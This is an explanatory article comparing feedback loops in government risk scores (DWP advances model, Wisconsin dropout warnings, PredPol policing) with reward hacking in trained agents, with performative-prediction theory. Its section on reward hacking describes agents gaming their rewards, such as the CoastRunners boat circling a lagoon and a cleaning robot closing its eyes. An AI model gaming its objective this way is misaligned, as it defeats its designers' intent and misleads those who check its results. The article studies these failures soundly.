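# Feedback Loops in Government Prediction Systems and Reward Hacking in Trained AI Agents: How Far They Resemble Each Other

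## How risk scores and trained agents are built, and what is being compared

Public authorities in many countries use statistical models to help decide which benefit claims to check, which reports of child abuse to investigate and where to send police patrols. The model gives each case a risk score, a number that estimates how likely some outcome is, and officials turn first to the cases with the highest scores. The agency records what they find and later fits the next version of the model to those records. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data that later train or evaluate it. Because of this loop, a model can keep looking accurate while it drifts away from the purpose the agency adopted it for.

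A different branch of research studies agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Their best-known failure is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without achieving what its designers intended. Reward hacking superficially resembles the feedback loops in government prediction systems, since in both a number stays good after it has stopped measuring what people took it to measure. Researchers have developed ways to detect and correct each problem, and a method for one is more likely to work on the other if the two share a mechanism.

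### A risk score, from old files to new ones

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. A model scores requests for fraud risk before the money goes out. DWP describes the model in a fairness assessment from July 2025 and a technical record from December 2025, both titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale of its use under the law-enforcement exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, but the documents explain in outline how the model works.

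The department trains the model on past requests, using the characteristics of each claim and a record of how the request turned out. That outcome is the label, the answer the model learns to reproduce. UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reports from a National Audit Office study that the model was trained on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. Nobody observes fraud directly. When the department checks the model's performance, it counts a referral as correct if an official then refused payment. An official can refuse an honest applicant or pay a dishonest one, and the error stays in the record unless somebody appeals or the truth comes out some other way.

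Next comes the fitting. The model is a binary classifier: it takes the characteristics $x$ of a request and returns a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of fraud. Its output depends on a set of adjustable parameters $\theta$. In the standard form of the method, a computer searches for the parameters that make the outputs agree as closely as possible with the labels of $n$ past cases:

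$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if past request $i$ counted as fraudulent and 0 if it did not, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's output for that request, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows with the difference between them. Rudner and Toner (2021), in their policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, call such a formula an objective function, a mathematical expression of how well a model does at the goal a person has set. The procedure learns about fraud only through $y$.

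To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, staff review the claims that score above it. Fitting the model does not determine where to set the threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest people, and the number of staff also limits the choice.

A DWP employee then reviews all the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the score or know that a model sent the case. The department also mixes in a random sample of low-scoring requests, partly so that staff cannot assume every case is suspicious. When the model flags a request and the employee approves it, the median delay is one day. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, says the department does not use machine learning models "to refer claims directly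 for fraud investigation". A high score on an advance leads to a check before payment.

The official's decision is recorded as the outcome of that request and can become a label for the next model. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) showed the department's scoring of benefit claims as a cycle of six steps, the last of which returns the review outcome to the algorithm. The department retrains the model on data it gathered while the previous version was in use, either when performance falls significantly or when a fairness check finds disparities. In July 2025 it chose to retrain because of disparities. The model had referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but officials refused payment in the older group's referrals only 0.58 times as often. It had also referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for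 UK nationals, though officials refused payment in about the same share of referrals for both groups.

That check is sensible and did find something, but it measures the model against officials' decisions. So does the department's headline figure, that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. If officials tend to misjudge some group of applicants, the same misjudgement can enter the labels, the performance figure and the fairness check. The question will soon concern more people. In July 2025 this was the department's only machine learning model in live service at scale. By November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing another to select Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions.

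### An agent, from action to reward

Reinforcement learning, the method behind trained agents, does without a file of correct answers. The agent acts in some environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, nowadays usually a neural network that assigns every available action a probability. Training repeats a short cycle. The agent observes the situation, the policy yields an action, the environment changes and returns a reward. After many such steps the learning algorithm adjusts the policy, so that actions with more reward after them become more likely. The goal is the highest expected total over a whole run of $T$ steps:

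$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \,\right]$$

The $\pi$ under the expectation sign means that an agent's own actions determine which situations it meets next, and therefore which rewards it can still collect. The formula for the risk score instead sums over a list of cases that is already complete. Retraining reduces this difference, because the next list depends partly on what the last model flagged.

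The standard example of an agent going wrong comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on the game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players understand that the goal is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route and no direct reward for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so they had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

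The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear shortly after a boat knocks them over. It circled there, timing its movement to hit them each time they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The training procedure worked as designed. A policy that steers at random hits a few targets by accident and earns points, and the update makes the steering that earned them more likely. Points from the lagoon count as much as points from the racecourse, and the lagoon has more of them. Finishing the race could affect the policy only through the score, and it added very little to the score.

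Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see the problem. Rudner and Toner observe that the simplest failures of this kind usually become obvious before a system goes into use, and that policymakers should worry more about subtle ones that appear slowly, over long periods or only at large scale. A risk score could fail in this slower way, because officials can't directly see the fraud that the model missed.

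### Proxies, and two laws about them

The game score and the official's refusal are both proxies, which people measure and optimise in place of the real aim. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want), the design specification (the proxy they write into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). For the boat, these were finishing the race, scoring points and circling a lagoon. For the advances model, the ideal specification is presumably to stop fraudulent payments without holding up honest ones, and the design specification is to reproduce past outcomes. The revealed specification is a pattern of referrals that the department found partly wrong.

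The choice of a proxy can also be a policy choice. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) discusses a tool from Santa Clara County, California, that uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year. The county aimed to give those people priority for permanent housing and so reduce costs. High cost may well go with high need, but young people may cost little now and suffer more over the long term. Women, immigrants and minorities may also have lower costs for reasons unrelated to what they need. Even if the model predicted cost perfectly, the county could still give housing to people who need it less.

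The tool already has this problem on the day it goes live. Two older observations, one from economics and one from social psychology, describe what happens to a measure once people rely on it.

Around 1970, when Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, work there found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. If the relationship held, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, and it used this as one argument for dropping direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest. The broad measure of money grew far faster than the relationship predicted, and within a couple of years the equation had failed. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), which began as a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of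 Australia, is the source of what economists now call Goodhart's law, which Goodhart later described as a jocular footnote. The law is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

The Bank of England estimated its equation from how banks were behaving, then adopted a policy that changed their behavior. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, leaves out this change, which is the most useful part of the story. An agency that acts on a risk score may similarly change the data behind the score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews this possibility under the name "performative prediction".

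Campbell's law puts more weight on people with something to gain. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the psychologist Donald Campbell, claims that the more heavily a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the social process it was meant to monitor. Campbell had presented a version of the argument at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974.

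One of Campbell's examples shows both at once. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could improve the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which corrupted the number. They could also offer leniency to a burglar caught in the act if he confessed to other unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed. Burglars who confessed to the most crimes then got lighter sentences, so the damage reached the courts as well as the statistics. Campbell rightly called this evidence predominantly anecdotal, but the mechanism is easy to follow. The officers knew what the number was for and had reasons to raise it. A fitted model has no career interests, so Campbell's account cannot be applied to it without changes.

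### A feedback loop on a list of reward hacks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a starting point for comparing feedback loops with reward hacking. It sets out research problems about accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking, which it informally describes as a clever, easy solution that maximises the designer's written objective while perverting its intent. A formal definition came later. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot earns reward for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes.

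They then listed six ways the problem can arise. An agent may see only part of what it is supposed to achieve, as the robot does. A complicated system is more likely to contain an exploitable bug. A reward that is itself a learned model may be badly wrong for some inputs. A sufficiently capable agent might tamper with the sensor that computes its reward. The other two are Goodhart's law, illustrated by a robot that pours bleach down the drain because its designers rewarded the use of cleaning supplies, and feedback loops.

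The example there is an algorithm that places advertisements and displays the more popular ones in larger type. Suppose two ads are equally useful, but by luck the first gets 55 clicks in an hour and the second 45. The algorithm then shows the first in larger type, which draws more clicks, and those clicks count as further evidence of popularity. A small, brief burst of attention can thus make an ad permanently dominant. The designers meant clicks to show which ads people found useful, but the loop obscures that information. Amodei and colleagues call this a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation breaks because part of the objective amplifies itself.

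The example looks much like a worry about predictive policing if recorded offences replace clicks and more patrols replace larger type. But it fits the paper's own description of reward hacking rather loosely, because it is hard to see what the clever solution is. The designers chose the rule about type size, and Amodei and colleagues attribute the feedback to the "deployment strategy", meaning the way people used the algorithm, whereas the boat learned to circle during training. The paper covers the example in one paragraph and does not pursue this difference.

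It also treated such cases as a fairly minor problem in the simple systems of its day. Engineers can notice an obviously broken ad loop in testing, or replace the system when results are poor, with some lost revenue. A benefits office has no sales figures to check, and its count of refused payments is itself produced by the feedback loop.

The three tests below break the resemblance into parts so that the cases can be compared on equal terms. They were devised for this reference, not taken from Amodei and colleagues or any other source, and different criteria might sort the cases differently.

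1. The measure differs from the aim.
2. The system can influence the measure.
3. Training or selection favours that influence.

The cleaning robot meets all three tests. The messes in view can differ from the messes in the office, the robot can change what is in view by closing its eyes, and training makes it more likely to close them because doing so is rewarded. Suppose instead that the robot's camera cuts out whenever it drives over a certain rug, and its designers discard all footage from those moments before they update the policy. The robot would then meet only the first two tests. It would still affect the count of visible messes, but nothing in its training would encourage it to drive to the rug.

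The third test includes selection because people can do the favouring without a learning algorithm. An agency that tries several models and keeps the one with the best figures might unknowingly keep the one that does most to improve its own figures.

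## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicts

An agent in a video game changes its score through its own actions, while a forecast changes its outcome through the actions of people who hear it or officials who use it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered this argument in 1954 using the same idea. It can be shown on a square graph, with the published forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, its curve runs unbroken from the left side to the right, so it must meet the diagonal,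 where forecast and outcome are equal. A forecast at that point comes true even though everyone has heard it.

That argument gives no method for finding the forecast, and a forecast that comes true may still be a bad one to publish. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, took up both problems for machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to applicants its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes default more likely, which helps make the prediction come true. A navigation app can instead make its own prediction wrong by sending so many drivers down a quiet road that the road fills up. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use the traffic example to show that performative prediction is broader than the popular version of Goodhart's law, because nobody in the example is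 trying to fool the app.

### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo and colleagues replace a fixed list of past cases with a distribution map, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. For each model $\theta$ that an agency might deploy, the map gives the distribution of cases $z$ (characteristics and outcomes together) that would result. The agency doesn't know this map and can only learn about it by deploying a model and observing the data that follow. In the basic theory, the distribution depends only on the current model, so a model produces the same distribution of cases in its tenth year as in its first. This is a strong simplification when people have lived under a scoring system for a decade.

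The performative risk of a model is its average penalty on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The model appears here in both the penalty $\ell$ and the data. A performatively optimal model minimizes this number.

Agencies do something simpler. They retrain, choosing whichever model best fits the data from the time when model $\theta_k$ was in use:

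$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. An agency can check for stability by refitting the model on current data and seeing whether it changes. It has no comparable check for optimality, because it would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model's own use would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because nothing in the available data contradicts them.

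### An invented employment office

Suppose an employment office publishes, for a group of jobseekers with similar records, the risk $t$ that one of them will still be out of work in a year. Employers see the figure and become warier of hiring as it rises. The true rate of long unemployment becomes

$$q(t) = 0.4 + 0.5\,t$$

The office fits its forecast by minimizing squared error, so the best fit to any batch of data is the rate observed in it. It starts by announcing 0.4. That raises the true rate to 0.6, so after retraining the office announces 0.6, which raises the rate to 0.7. The next forecasts are 0.7, 0.75 and 0.775, and the sequence approaches 0.8. At 0.8 the forecast is exactly right, because $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, and retraining no longer changes it.

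The expected squared error of a forecast $t$ is $q(1-q) + (q-t)^2$, where $q$ is the rate at which the outcome occurs. The first term measures how unpredictable the yes-or-no outcome is, and it is largest when the rate is one half. The second is the squared difference between the forecast and the rate.

| Announced risk | True rate | Unpredictability | Miss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
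| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Substituting for $q$ simplifies the total to $0.4 - 0.3t$, which falls steadily as $t$ rises from 0 to 1. The office therefore gets its lowest error by forecasting $t = 1$, which tells employers that nobody in the group will find work. This forecast is wrong, since a tenth of them do, and it leaves more people unemployed than a forecast of 0.8 would. The error is lower because the forecast makes their outcomes easier to predict.

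Retraining never finds the forecast of 1, because it tests each candidate on data already collected. While the office announces 0.8, a forecast of 1 has an error of 0.20 on the current data, compared with 0.16 for the existing forecast. The error drops to 0.10 only after the office switches and employers react. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects in performative risk. A model can reduce this risk by learning, which means fitting current conditions, or by steering, which means moving the world to conditions that are easier to fit. Switching from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.04 to the error through worse learning and removes 0.10 through steering.

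Squared error is lower when the unemployment rate is close to either 0 or 1, but in this example the office can get close only to 1. An office that retrains ends up with a self-consistent forecast. An office that instead tried several forecasts in the field and kept the one with the lowest error would end up with the more harmful forecast. The example does not show whether any training procedure actually reduces error in this way.

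In a two-sided version by Perdomo and colleagues, one type of person has a better-than-even chance of some outcome, the other type has a worse-than-even chance, and each forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the types more than the stable model does. If the base chances differ from even odds by 0.2 and the pull is 0.2, the stable forecast for the likelier type is 0.75, which matches the true rate. The optimal forecast is about 0.83, although the true rate under it is only about 0.77.

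### When retraining settles down

The employment office's forecasts converged because each round halved the remaining gap, from 0.4 to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for this kind of convergence, using three quantities.

Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$, is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into another, counting both how much has to move and how far. In the example the rate moves by 0.5 for each unit of announced risk, so $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the penalty changes when the data change by one unit, and a large $\beta$ means that small changes in the data can pull hard on the model. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is how steeply the penalty curves upward on either side of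 the best model. If $\gamma$ is large, the data pin the model down firmly. Retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

$$\frac{\varepsilon \beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most this ratio. For squared error in the example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.5, which is the halving.

To see why, we can compare two versions of a model before and after retraining. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models. The slope of the average penalty then differs by at most $\beta$ times the difference in the data. The best fit is where the slope is zero, and because the penalty curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$, the best fit moves by at most the change in slope divided by $\gamma$. The retrained models are therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the originals.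 If this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining makes models from all starting points converge.

If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. The simplest counterexample in the paper uses a threshold. Suppose, as an illustration, that a school helps every student whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least one half, that its help always works, and that every student without help drops out. If the model predicts 1 for everybody, everybody gets help and graduates. The next model learns from those graduates and predicts 0 for everybody, so nobody gets help and everybody drops out. The model after that predicts 1 again, and the cycle repeats forever because no stable model exists.

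The condition fails because a tiny change in the prediction near one half flips the outcome. Governments very often use thresholds to act on risk scores, so the example is less artificial than it looks. The problem is less severe in a large and varied population, because a small change to the model then moves only a few people across the threshold.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that a stable model can lie at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ from an optimal one, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the penalty can change with the data. They present this limit as good news for retraining, which it is when people barely respond to predictions. For the employment office, the limit is 0.5 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The actual distance is 0.2, which is enough to separate a correct forecast from one that implies employers should give up on everybody.

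### Accurate forecasts with the largest error

People who check risk scores often ask whether the scores are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the outcome happens in 30 percent of the cases given a 30 percent risk, and likewise for every other figure. Morgenstern's worry was in effect that no influential forecaster could be calibrated. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster always can be, with a practical amount of data and computing, if its predictions affect outcomes but not people's recorded characteristics. The proof does not assume that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions, so it covers outcomes that change abruptly at a threshold, but the forecaster may have to randomise its predictions.

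One algorithm that achieves this forecasts cases one at a time. For each possible forecast, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts, and it picks the forecast at which the weighted errors cancel. After $n$ cases it has $n$ slightly different forecasting rules, and it draws one at random for each new case. The calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, about as fast as it could if the predictions had no effect on anyone.

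For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo then shows that a forecaster who meets a demanding version of calibration is also stable. The trouble is how bad a stable forecaster can be. The proof uses a world with no characteristics at all, just a forecast $p$ and a true rate that responds to it:

$$g(p) = \begin{cases} p + 0.01 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ p - 0.01 & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

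No single forecast is ever right, because the rate always ends up one percentage point away. But suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin and announces either 0.5 or a number a hair above it. The true rate is 0.51 after one announcement and about 0.49 after the other, so on average it matches the forecast. Any test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly alike will pass this forecaster. (A test that separated 0.5 from 0.5001 would find the one-point misses.)

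Since the forecast is always about one half and the outcome is always 0 or 1, the squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0 would have lowered both the true rate and the error to 0.01, and announcing 1 would also have given an error of 0.01. The calibrated forecaster therefore has 25 times the error of the best available forecasts, and that error is within 0.0001 of the largest any forecast could have here.

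This example is extreme, because outcomes land within one point of whatever the forecaster announces, but it shows why an agency can't treat calibration as evidence that its predictions are harmless or even informative. Squared error isn't good evidence either. If the outcome is long-term unemployment, announcing 0 nearly eliminates it and announcing 1 makes it nearly universal, yet both forecasts get the same score. An agency that prefers one of these outcomes has to include that preference in the objective.

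### What changed in 2026

Until recently, most guarantees of stability required people to respond to predictions weakly and smoothly. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (January 2026), Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues showed that once the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is even slightly above the limit of 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect a fast method. They also proved, without assuming that no fast method exists, that every algorithm that works by retraining needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

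In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this obstacle by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. An agency keeps every model it has deployed and draws one at random for each decision. Farina and Perdomo show that this mixture is stable, however people respond, as long as the models came from a no-regret algorithm. An algorithm's regret is the total penalty of the models it used minus the total penalty of the single model that would have done best on the same data. In a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

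The proof is short because the two definitions nearly coincide. Low regret means that, on the data they produced, the deployed models did almost as well as any fixed alternative would have done. A stable mixture must meet the same condition, apart from sampling noise, which averages out. Many standard methods have low regret, including retraining on all the data gathered so far instead of only the latest batch, if the penalty is strongly convex.

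Farina and Perdomo apply this to the threshold example, where ordinary retraining swings between 0 and 1 forever. When all past data is included, the forecasts settle close to one half, and the mixture has close to the lowest possible error. In the school example, though, the students' outcomes still alternate. A forecast of one half triggers help and everybody graduates, which lowers the running average to just below one half, so the next year's students get no help and drop out. The forecasts are now stable, but half the students still fail to graduate, even though the school could have helped all of them do so.

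Common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops only in the narrow sense that they remove the reason to keep changing the model. Farina and Perdomo state that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open which conditions would rule this out.

Their method also needs many deployments, which are often the expensive part. Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number to roughly $d \log(1/\delta)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the model and $\delta$ is how far from perfect stability the agency will accept. In earlier methods, the number grew as a power of $1/\delta$, which is exponentially more. The new algorithm repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models. If the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 1, the agency can also average the parameters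 of the mixture to get a single stable model without randomising.

For high accuracy, they prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. With 40 parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 180 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A social media company might deploy that many times in a few years, but a government agency that retrains annually would need about 180 years.

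A pilot programme raises a different problem, because the agency learns from a sample and then applies the model to everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a German job centre that gives training places to people with a high predicted risk of long unemployment. If the training works, these people find jobs sooner, which makes the predictions partly wrong. Suppose the employment service tries the model in Bavaria and then extends it to the whole country. In the worst case, people in the pilot behave as predicted and the rest of the population does the reverse, so the model looks better in testing than it will be in use. Rodemann and colleagues prove guarantees on how reliably the agency can learn about the population, and these guarantees weaken as it changes that population by assigning more people to training. They illustrate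 the guarantees with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, but do not measure how much any real prediction changed.

All of this theory also assumes that outcomes become known for everyone in the data. It does not cover selective labels, where an agency sees outcomes only for the cases it chose to investigate.

### A school warning system in Wisconsin

One attempt to measure the effect of a prediction comes from Wisconsin. From 2012 the state's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time. It used more than 40 characteristics, including test scores, family income, race and school size. Every year the department fitted new models to data from the five most recent groups of pupils whose outcomes it knew. It therefore trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on data from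 pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16, so any effect of the scores took years to appear in the training data.

A high-risk label in this system is supposed to prompt schools to help the pupil, who then graduates despite the prediction. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, tested whether that happened. The department put a margin of about 0.03 on either side of each score and labelled a pupil high-risk if even the upper end fell below 0.785. A pupil whose upper end was 0.784 got the high-risk label, and one at 0.786 got a moderate label. These two pupils are almost alike in the data available to the model, so a regression discontinuity design can estimate the label's effect from any jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

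Among 1,888 pupils near the cutoff for the high-risk label, in districts that used the system, the label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6, so the data are compatible with a large benefit and with no effect. Five points is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. A moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one raised the chance by an estimated 2.2 points, and that interval also includes zero.

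The system sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 percent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. But this gap can't show whether the labels helped anyone. Helping high-risk pupils graduate on time would have narrowed it, and if schools had succeeded with all of them, the model would have looked useless at telling pupils apart.

Calibration is no more help. The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, which is the direction one would expect if the warnings worked. The errors look too large for that to be the main explanation, though. White pupils with scores around 0.35 graduated about 80 percent of the time, a gap of some 45 points, compared with an estimated effect of 5. (The estimate applies only near the cutoff, so a larger effect on pupils with very low scores remains possible.)

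In later theoretical work, Farina and Perdomo cite this study as empirical evidence that graduation rates jump at the cutoff, and use this to argue that the older smoothness assumptions fail in practice. Their argument about thresholds may well be right, but the study supports it less strongly than they suggest, because the Wisconsin estimate is also consistent with no jump at all.

Researchers also cannot easily find out what happened between the label and the outcome. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but did not require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received before the system ended in 2023. If the true effect was zero, the help may have failed, or schools may have given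 pupils on both sides of the cutoff the same help, or no help at all.

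## Policing: finding crime where officers are sent

Wisconsin eventually learned which pupils had graduated, whatever label their schools had seen, but police have no complete record of crime. Victims usually report burglaries, while police often learn of drug possession only because an officer was there to notice it. A forecast that changes where officers are sent can therefore change the crime figures without changing how much crime occurs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes decisions that feed back into the outcome itself from those that feed back into the data on which an agency retrains its model.

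### How PredPol chose where to send patrols

PredPol was an American company that sold police departments daily forecasts of where crime would happen. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe how the method worked in Los Angeles. The software divided each police division into squares 150 metres across, about the size of a city block. Early every morning it took the past 365 days of recorded burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, and estimated the rate of crime in each square $n$ at time $t$:

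$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega\,(t - t_n^i)}$$

The background rate $\mu_n$ is high in squares with many incidents over the year. The sum adds a temporary rise for every past incident, where $t_n^i$ is the time of the incident and $\omega$ is how fast its effect fades. With an invented value of 0.1 per day for $\omega$, the rise would halve about once a week. Seismologists use the same kind of formula for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For crime, the idea is that a successful burglary makes another one nearby more likely for a while. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.

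The software ranked the squares and mapped the top 20 for each shift. Officers received the map at roll call and were told to "get in the box" whenever they had spare time, and to use their own judgement once there.

The formula doesn't use race or income. It also doesn't account for where officers have been, so it cannot distinguish a square with more crime from a square with more police. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) divides the records into reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, and discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. The forecasts directly affect discovered incidents because they determine where officers patrol. Recorded incidents are a much better proxy for car theft than for drug use.

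### A simulated year in Oakland

To find out how far police records depart from actual crime, researchers need a measure of crime that does not come from the police. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, chose drug use because a national health survey asks people about it. They combined the 2011 survey with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in West Oakland and around International Boulevard as elsewhere in the city. Both areas have largely non-white, low-income populations.

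Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents for patrols at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The simulated patrols in this part of the study didn't change the records, so the disparity came from the existing data and not from feedback.

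To simulate feedback, they assumed that officers observe 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and they added these extra crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere then kept widening, compared with a run without the added crimes.

Lum and Isaac assumed the 20 percent figure and did not measure how much more drug crime a patrol finds by being present. Critics also objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because an outside measure existed. The feedback result doesn't depend on that choice, Lum argued, because targeted patrols would make the records unrepresentative even if they began as a fair sample of crime. That is right if patrols find crimes that would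 otherwise go unrecorded, but it is less convincing for burglary, where the police usually depend on a victim's call. The Markup (2021), an American newsroom that investigates technology, also noted that the study used no predictions that PredPol had supplied to a police force.

### Two areas and an urn

A one-year simulation can show a trend but not where it ends. Ensign and colleagues took up that question with a model simple enough to solve on paper. A single officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, red for A and black for B. Every day goes as follows:

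1. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and luck. That value is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely. If it starts with six red and four black, A's long-run share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. If it starts with hundreds of balls, luck hardly matters and the share stays close to its starting value. On average the loop doesn't enlarge an existing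 bias in this case, but the officer never learns that the two areas have the same crime rate.

Now let the crime rate be 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B. Ensign and colleagues call an allocation correct if it matches each area's share of crime, so A should get 10 of every 21 patrols, or 47.6 percent. An officer who starts by dividing the time evenly will collect records in the correct ratio, 10 to 11. But if patrols then follow that ratio, the next records arrive in the ratio 100 to 121, because B now has both more crime per visit and more visits. The old balls dilute this effect but never reverse it. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 percent with probability 1.

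Checking the model's predictions against police records would not reveal the problem, because once all patrols go to B, all newly recorded incidents are in B too, as the model predicted.

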